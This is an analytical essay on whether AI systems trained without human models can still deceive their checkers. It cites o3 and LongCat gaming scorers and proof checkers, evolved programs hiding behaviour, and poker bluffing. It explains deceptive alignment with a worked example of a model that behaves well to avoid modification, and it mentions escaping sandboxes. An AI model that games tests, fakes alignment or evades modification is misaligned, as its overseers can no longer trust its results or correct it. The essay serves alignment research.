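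o3 is the strongest candidate, since it said that one of its plans went against the user's intentions. But knowing that a user would object is different from trying to mislead the user, and o3 usually described its hacks openly. METR also suggests that a model might treat such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

To apply the behavioural test for intention, researchers could promise o3 a perfect score whatever it submitted, then see whether it still rewrote the scorer's comparison. If it stopped, that would suggest it had been cheating for the score, but not that it had intended to make anyone believe something false.

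Ward's definition of intention, as Starace and colleagues summarise it, also implies that an agent cannot intentionally cause an outcome it has no influence over. o3 searched the coding contest task for answers that weren't there, so under this definition it could not have intentionally caused a false pass by reading them, even if it was trying to.

We have evidence that the bluffing models represented the truth, but none about their aims. Bottman and Oblomkov cite related work by Taufeeque and others, in which a probe fitted to coding tasks could still distinguish hacked code from honest code after reinforcement learning. General deception probes did much worse. A model may therefore represent the difference between a hack and honest work without representing the hack as deception, though a general probe could also fail for other reasons.

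None of the cases establishes intentional deception. For LongCat, the question is open because its developers tested only whether its proofs were valid, not what the model represented about those proofs.

### Whether code can be deceived

A critic could accept all of this and still object to the word "deception", arguing that a test suite has no beliefs, so a program that gets past it has only exploited a badly written rule.

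Some definitions support the critic. *AI Deception*, for example, requires the receiver to form a false belief. Smith and colleagues require the sender to have beliefs, and argue that an agent without them "can't really mislead". Their view of belief is fairly liberal and doesn't require an explicit representation, but it would still be hard to apply to an Avida organism.

On a functional account of deception, the receiver only has to respond to the signal. Sara Mitri and colleagues evolved groups of small robots that earned rewards for finding food and avoiding poison. Both were red lights that looked the same from a distance, and each robot could switch on a blue light of its own. In some groups, robots came to treat blue as a sign of food, and their competitors then evolved to show blue at the poison. In other experiments, robots lit up after finding food but parked behind it, where the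 others couldn't see them. Lehman and colleagues compare the false signals to dishonest signalling in nature. If fireflies can deceive one another without forming intentions, there seems to be no reason these robots can't.

A test suite, unlike a robot, loses nothing by being wrong. Skyrms's definition of deception would therefore exclude test suites, because it requires the receiver to lose something, but Artiga and Paternotte's does not require this. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) also uses a definition broad enough to include test suites, under which a misrepresentation of the truth is deception if it can cause some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit.

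The critic must also account for the people who rely on the verifier. Anyone who trusted the old Lean checks would have believed that LongCat had proved hundreds of theorems it had not, which is a false belief in the ordinary sense. But training depended only on the verifier's results, so the effect on people was not why the cheating persisted.

"Gaming" is therefore a fair description of how these systems got their scores. Whether it was also deception depends on the definition, but several of the cases clearly meet the functional definition.

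### Capable systems and human text

The systems that didn't learn from human text are simple evolved programs or narrow networks such as CycleGAN. The more capable systems are all language models, which did learn from it. If the two groups behave differently, we can't tell whether capability or human text is responsible.

Language models are the only systems for which there is good evidence that they represent the truth about their own false answers. They might have acquired this ability from human text, or any large enough network might develop it when trained on logic or code.

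None of these cases involves a highly capable system whose training gave it no model of humans. The hide-and-seek agents come closest because they learned without human examples. However, they could play only one simulated game, and their best-known exploit didn't make the reward record anything false.

LongCat's subject matter is closer to that of the STEM AI proposal, since it wrote mathematical proofs for a proof checker. But it has 560 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), and it was built from a general language model and kept most of that model's general knowledge. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports that it scored 79.2% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, compared with 80.5% for the earlier model.

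Testing more language models doesn't fill this gap, because they also learned from human text. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) used eight settings, some without coding, and found that every frontier model it tested exploited flaws in how the tasks were specified. This only makes it less likely that o3 was an exception.

A more useful experiment would be to train a network from scratch only on logic problems, then give it the rewards that Bottman and Oblomkov used. If it learned to bluff while a probe could still read the right answer from its internal values, then neither the bluffing nor the representation of the truth would require human text.

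## What training without human models rules out and what it leaves possible

A network trained only on logic might deceive an automated checker and still be safer than a language model that does the same, because people could examine the network's work and it would have learned nothing about how they do that. The main argument of *Thoughts on Human Models* is about how useful such an examination is.

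### The independent audit

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine asking an AI to design the mass transit system for a new city. Its developers first run it in a sandbox on data from invented cities, including some outlandish ones. The designs look reasonable, and the AI supplies measurements and arguments to support them. The developers must then decide whether to trust it with the real city.

A system that knows a lot about transit but nothing about the developers who judge its designs can't aim directly at their approval. If it also has a model of what people approve of, some of its effort may have gone into making the designs look good. A bad design that looks good may be easier to produce than a good one, so the developers' approval is weaker evidence that a design is good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a student who has studied past papers gets a mark that partly reflects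 skill at taking the exam rather than knowledge of the subject.

Code would judge a STEM AI's designs during training, and people would judge them afterwards. To illustrate how the two checks combine, using invented numbers, suppose the system produces 10 million designs and one in 1,000 is good. An automated verifier passes every good design and one bad design in 10,000. Training then rewards whatever passes, which increases the number of bad designs that pass by a factor of 100. For simplicity, the number of good designs stays the same, and human auditors never reject a good one.

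| Designs that remain | Good | Bad | Share that are good |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passed by the verifier, before training | 10,000 | 999 | 91% |
| Passed by the verifier, after training | 10,000 | 99,900 | 9% |
| Also passed by auditors who catch 90% of bad designs | 10,000 | 9,990 | 50% |
| Also passed by auditors who catch 10% of bad designs | 10,000 | 89,910 | 10% |

The last row represents a system that has learned what people miss. In general, the odds that a design is good after both checks are

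[g / (1 − g)] × 1 / (fm)

where *g* is the share of all designs that are good, *f* is the share of bad designs that the verifier passes, and *m* is the share of those that the auditors miss. Training against the verifier raises *f* whether or not the system knows anything about people. Knowledge of people raises *m*. Training without human models therefore protects an independent second check, but leaves the first one as exposed as before.

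How much this helps depends on how good the auditors would otherwise have been. People couldn't see CycleGAN's hidden pattern, and few could judge a million-line proof by reading it. For work like this, *m* might be close to 1 even if the system had never learned about people.

### In-loop and outer-loop optimisation

Even without human models, an audit loses some of its independence if developers act on its results. When auditors find a strange or flawed design, the developers will probably reject it and try to fix the system that produced it. Over several rounds, this favours versions of the system whose flaws the auditors don't notice.

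Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this problem and call it *outer-loop optimisation*, the selection pressure from developers inspecting, rejecting and rebuilding whole systems. They contrast it with *in-loop optimisation*, the pressure from a check applied at every training step. They consider the outer loop less worrying because its pressure is weaker and less frequent. A training run might apply the verifier millions of times, while developers might rebuild the system a few dozen times.

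*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that validating against a detector also differs in kind from training against it. In its example, developers have many ideas for training an AI with the goals they intend, but 90% of these ideas produce an AI with other goals. 90% of the AIs with the intended goals pass the developers' test, and 90% of the others fail it. Out of 100 AIs, nine of the ten with the intended goals pass, and so do nine of the other 90. If the developers discard each AI that fails and try another idea until one passes, that AI has a 50% chance of having the intended goals.

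Now suppose training penalises failing the test. In this example, a small change is enough to turn a bad AI that fails into a bad AI that passes. Training would probably make that change, so almost every AI would pass, and the chance that a passing AI is good would fall back to about 10%.

The post illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate "I want a million pounds", and the first to succeed speaks French. Bob uses the same test but advertises it on a poster one street away, so the first passer-by looks up the phrase.

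Real developers are somewhere between Alice and Bob. They use earlier failures to decide what to try next rather than rebuilding at random, and the post acknowledges that this can gradually fit a system to the test. By its calculation, if only 1% of AIs are good and they are only twice as likely to pass, discarding the failures raises the chance of a good one to just 2%. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some checks are more useful in training and others are more useful held back for testing, and that how well developers can measure the result depends on what they leave out of training.

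These arguments favour keeping human judgement out of the training loop. A STEM AI would be trained this way, unlike a model trained on human feedback. The verifier can't be kept out, because training has to use it, but developers could keep some other code out, such as a second simulator that never contributes to the reward.

### Persuasion and known human errors

Training without human models should make persuasion much harder. To talk an engineer into approving a bad bridge, a system needs a language the engineer understands and some idea of which arguments work. In the puzzle with three guards, AlphaEvolve's false claim of a system override depended on such knowledge. A search over numbers would be very unlikely to produce that claim.

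Training without human models should also make it harder for a system to exploit errors that people are known to make. Auditors get tired, skim long documents and trust confident summaries. A system that has read about these habits can put a flaw on page 400, where a tired auditor may miss it. A system that hasn't read about them might also put the flaw there, but only by chance, and it would be just as likely to choose page 1.

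Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system with accurate models of people needs to change relatively little to start using those models for manipulation. A programming mistake could be enough. A similar mistake in a system that knows only about puzzles would probably do less damage.

Garrabrant now emphasises a different advantage. If a system isn't supposed to think about people at all, developers can treat any sign of such thinking inside it as a warning. He thinks researchers might, after 20 years of work, be able to distinguish a model thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he sees no hope of distinguishing a model that thinks about people to help them from one that does so to manipulate them.

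### Deception that needs no model of people

A system trained without human models can still conceal things from the code that checks it. The Avida organisms and CycleGAN did so with no information about how people think, so withholding that information would not have prevented it.

A false verdict can also mislead people who trust it. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, studies a harder version of this problem, in which someone tampers with sensors so that they show a convincing fiction. A fake video has to look coherent to viewers, but a verifier's verdict may be just the word "pass", which looks the same whether it is right or wrong. The less information a check gives people, the less a system needs to know about them to mislead them through it.

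A system may also learn about people from material that never mentions them. Kumar and Garrabrant call this an implicit human model. A transit system is for people to use, so even a purely technical description of the task contains information about where they live and how long they will wait. Abstract puzzles reveal something about their designer, especially if the designer chose them because they resemble problems people care about.

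Computer code is a likely source. Suppose programmers usually test their work on short lists and small numbers, and a system trains on 100,000 of their test suites. It could learn that a program that fails only on long lists will usually pass. This is a model of how people err, even though the system may not represent programmers as people. What the system learned could also weaken the audit. If the auditors test programs on a few short lists themselves, they will miss the same faults as the tests, and the 90% catch rate in the example above will fall.

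Developers could reduce this leakage by using problems that a program generates. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. But a capable system might still infer what its developers left out. *Truth and Advantage* makes this argument about an AI whose developers don't want it to notice that the Earth is round. The AI would probably find indirect evidence eventually, unless they restricted it so heavily that it could never invent trigonometry or telescopes. A system that designs medical devices or keyboards would also have indirect evidence about the people who use them.

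### Deceptive alignment

An AI might also behave well during training in order to pursue another goal later. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls this *deceptive alignment* and defines it without requiring the AI to understand the people running the training. The paper considers a model that has learned to search for ways to achieve a goal of its own, which may differ from the goal that training rewards. A deceptively aligned model pursues the rewarded goal only because the training algorithm would otherwise change the model.

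They propose three conditions:

- The model's own goal extends beyond the next change that training makes to it.
- The model represents the fact that a process is selecting it for achieving some goal, and has some idea of what that goal is.
- The model expects the threat of modification to go away eventually.

Their example is a robot on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as many times as possible. It will run five times, and training can modify it only after the first and second runs. If it goes to B in either of those runs, training changes its goal to A, so it reaches B only once in total. If it goes to A in both, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the remaining three runs. The same reasoning applies whenever more than one run follows the end of training.

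The robot has to know how training works, but it doesn't need to know that people exist. Hubinger and colleagues state in a footnote that the model only has to represent the pressure that the training algorithm puts on it, not the algorithm itself. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes the second condition as understanding what humans "really want". That description suits a model trained on human feedback. For a STEM AI, the rewarded goal would be whatever the verifier accepts, and its training would give it plenty of evidence about that.

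A model could learn about its situation in several ways. Training tends to instill any information about the rewarded goal that helps the model score better, and Hubinger and colleagues think this might happen even in models with modest abilities. A model could also use facts from its tasks. In their example, a system that forecasts technology shares might receive data on current AI methods and use it to work out what it is. A STEM AI that designs software could easily learn the same thing, since machine learning is a branch of engineering. More advanced models might reason about why they receive these particular tasks, or notice that they seem well designed for a purpose.

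*Simple experiments with deceptive alignment* reduces the problem to numbers. The model has to output a number, and training rewards numbers close to zero. The model's own goal is to keep its output close to another number, θ, over all its runs, both in training and afterwards. Training adjusts θ by gradient descent, which means changing it in small steps in the direction that reduces the square of the output. If the model simply outputs θ, each step changes it to

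θ(1 − 2α)

where α is the step size. With α = 0.1, a θ of 10 shrinks to about 1.1 after ten steps. If the model outputs zero during training instead, the error is already as low as it can be, so θ stays at 10 and the model can pursue it later. The set-up gives the model its long-term goal from the start, so it can illustrate the incentive but not how likely a real network is to acquire such a goal.

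A model that can't tell whether training has ended might still gamble. Hubinger and colleagues calculate that if the robot doesn't know which run it is in, it does best by going to B at random some of the time. The Avida organisms that used their faster routine only occasionally behaved similarly, but they had no goals, and their behavior came from selection rather than planning.

None of the systems in the earlier cases is known to meet all three conditions. The last may be the hardest to meet, because a model can't easily discover by trial and error that training will end. Hubinger and colleagues describe deceptive alignment as hypothetical and say it's unclear when training would encourage long-term goals.

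Avoiding human models might still reduce the risk. Hubinger suggests that a system that models humans or other agents is more likely to behave like an agent itself. Avoiding human models could also limit what a deceptively aligned model achieves once it stops pretending, because it would find its programmers harder to manipulate.

A broader restriction would address more of the problem. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI whose developers prevent it from modelling minds in more than limited detail, including the minds of other AIs and, to some extent, its own. This would directly affect the second condition. But the page notes that such an AI would still require solutions to most other safety problems, and developers would need a way to enforce the restriction.

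### Bluffing learned from the rules of poker

Poker provides better evidence that a system can learn to mislead an opponent without studying people. Kuhn completely solved a small version of the game in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* in 1950, although many people once thought poker was beyond mathematics because bluffing looks like a matter of psychology.

The deck has three cards, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Two players put in one unit each and get one card each. The first player can bet another unit or pass. If one player bets, the other can match the bet or give up. If both bet or both pass, the higher card wins.

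Suppose the first player has the 2 and passes. The second player has either the 1 or the 3, with equal probability, and should always bet with the 3. Let *q* be the probability of betting with the 1, which is a bluff. If the first player gives up after a bet, the loss is 1. Matching the bet wins 2 against the 1 and loses 2 against the 3, so the average result is

(2q − 2) / (1 + q)

This equals −1 when *q* is 1/3, so if the second player bluffs exactly a third of the time, the first player can't gain by switching between giving up and matching the bet. If the second player bluffs less often, the first player does better by always giving up, and the second player earns less with the 3. If the second player bluffs more often, the first player does better by always matching the bet, and the second player loses money on the bluffs.

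The second player's only optimal strategy includes this bluff and earns an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand if the first player also plays optimally. The right amount of bluffing depends only on the stakes. The second player should bluff one time in five when the bet is half the initial payment, but bluffing is no longer profitable when the bet is twice the initial payment.

The bluff counts as misinformation under Skyrms's measure. Before the bet, the first player should think the 1 and the 3 are equally likely. After it, they should assign a probability of 1/4 to the 1 and 3/4 to the 3. If the second player has the 1, the bet has halved the probability of the true state, a change of one bit. The first player can be misled in this way on that hand even if they know the second player's exact strategy.

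Kuhn derived this strategy mathematically, but a program can also learn to bluff by playing. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm describe Pluribus, a program they built to play six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It started by playing at random and learned by playing against copies of itself, without data from games played by people or earlier programs. After each simulated hand, it calculated how much better or worse each alternative action would have done, then made the better actions more likely. Training took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing time.

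During a match, Pluribus calculates how it would act with every hand it could be holding, then plays the action for the hand it has. If it bet only with strong hands, its opponents would learn to fold whenever it bet. In Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table*, Noam Brown says that Pluribus aims to be unpredictable, and the article describes bluffing as a strategy for Pluribus rather than a lie.

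Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus over 10,000 hands against groups of five professionals, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. It won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand). The standard error was 2.5, so the size of the advantage is uncertain, but the result was statistically significant. Pluribus had developed its strategy entirely by playing against itself, and it did not adapt to the habits of particular opponents.

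We can reasonably call these bluffs functional deception, because Pluribus kept making them in training when they led its opponents to respond in ways that benefited it. It is harder to say whether the bluffs are intentional. Smith and colleagues put a poker player's bluff at the top of their scale because the player acts on what someone else believes. Pluribus calculates how opponents might respond, but it doesn't need a separate representation of anyone's beliefs in the everyday sense.

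The poker program Pluribus shows that a system can learn to mislead skilled people without any data about them, if it learns in a setting that rewards misleading others. But its developers gave it the rules, including what its opponents could do and what they wanted. A system that works alone on proofs would not automatically know that it had an opponent, so Pluribus doesn't show that training on mathematics leads to bluffing.

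### How much harm a fooled checker can do

Fooling a proof checker may seem fairly harmless if the system knows nothing about people, because the false result hurts no one until someone acts on it, and the system has no way to arrange that. In Anthropic's experiment, a model that learned to hack tests went on to wider misconduct, but this probably depended on associations from human text, which a STEM AI would lack.

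This reply works best when people check results before using them. An engineer who trusted the simulator's score could have installed Feldt's brakes.

A system might also learn to get past a sandbox, a program that restricts what another program can do, as other systems have learned to get past tests. Kumar and Garrabrant list breaking into secure systems among the activities that a human model would make easier. A human model would help with guessing a password or tricking an employee, but many software faults have nothing to do with people. Hubinger and colleagues mention that a deceptively aligned model might exploit faults in the software it runs on to stop training from modifying it. Garrabrant finds reasoning about agents in general worrying, though less so than reasoning about humans, and he isn't sure that a very capable system could avoid it.

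Another reply is that developers can patch code but can't stop human auditors from getting tired. Lean's developers, for example, fixed the bug behind the false Collatz proof within an hour. If a system has to deceive something, it may be safer for it to deceive a proof checker than a person.

But someone has to notice a fault before it can be patched. Patching is also a form of outer-loop optimisation. If developers patch each loophole they find and then resume training, the surviving loopholes will tend to be those that developers find hard to spot.

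Independent proof checkers offer a stronger defence than patches to one program. In the example with 10 million designs, suppose the developers keep a second verifier out of training and it passes only one in 10,000 of the bad designs that got past the first. About ten bad designs would remain alongside 10,000 good ones, so 99.9% would be good, far better than the human audit achieved. This depends on the two verifiers having unrelated faults. A shared fault, such as the bug lean4lean copied from Lean's kernel, could cancel most of the benefit.

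People would still have to make sure that the specification describes the right thing, and their judgement is more trustworthy if no AI system has been trained against it.

### Giving up oversight of reasoning

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, accepts much of the case for avoiding human models but objects to what developers would give up. In a 2021 debate with Garrabrant, he distinguished feedback on a system's results from feedback on the process that produced them. A program can often judge results in physics or mathematics without any information about people. Feedback on the process usually comes from people who examine the system's reasoning and reward what they consider sound. A system trained on that feedback will learn something about the people who give it.

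Developers who want to avoid human models would therefore have to reward results alone, as in most of the earlier cases. A system could then reach those results through reasoning that nobody had approved.

How much information this feedback adds depends on the task. Shah roughly guessed that it might increase a physics system's information about people tenfold, but a marketing system's by only 1%, because marketing already requires so much of it. He thinks the task usually matters more than the source of feedback, and he favours steering AI towards work such as physics and engineering where possible. But he would not put resources into avoiding human models altogether.

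METR found that o3 usually described its hacks in ordinary language, which supports the concern that a system trained without human models would be harder to oversee. A system that had never learned a human language would leave no such descriptions, so researchers would have to work out its reasoning from its internal numbers. An audit of that system would be more independent, but the auditors would have less to examine.

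Reading a system's reasoning without training on it would keep the auditors' judgement out of the training loop and still give them a transcript. However, a system that writes readable transcripts has presumably learned from human text, so it would already know something about its readers.

Shah also doubted that a system without human models could compete. People have to tell an AI a great deal about what they want before it becomes very useful, and a system that understood all of that would understand people well. He expected developers to find it much easier to teach general reasoning from human examples than to have a system discover it alone. Developers have since largely done so, and the most capable current systems all learned from human text. He gave AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of a system that does valuable scientific work without learning from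 human text, but it works on a narrow problem.

He worries more about safety as systems become more capable. He mostly accepts that a system somewhat more capable than people would struggle to carry out a plan against them if it knew nothing about them. But a far more capable system with goals of its own might seek more resources, study the world to get them, and quickly learn about people in the process. Its developers would then have a system that understood people but had never been trained in what they wanted.

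Garrabrant replied that he wants to rely on such systems only temporarily, in the hope that they might solve a few technical problems, such as scanning brains in detail, that would make safer methods possible. He also thinks the two approaches carry different risks. A system that discovers reasoning for itself may think in ways nobody understands, while one that learns from people may become hard to oversee because helping people and manipulating them look alike inside the system. He considers both risks serious enough to justify working on both approaches.

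Shah and Garrabrant disagree largely about whether oversight can work. Shah expects people to become good enough at examining a system's reasoning to catch manipulation, so he sees little reason to give up the knowledge of humans that makes this possible. Garrabrant doubts that they will, and would rather build a system that should not be thinking about people at all.
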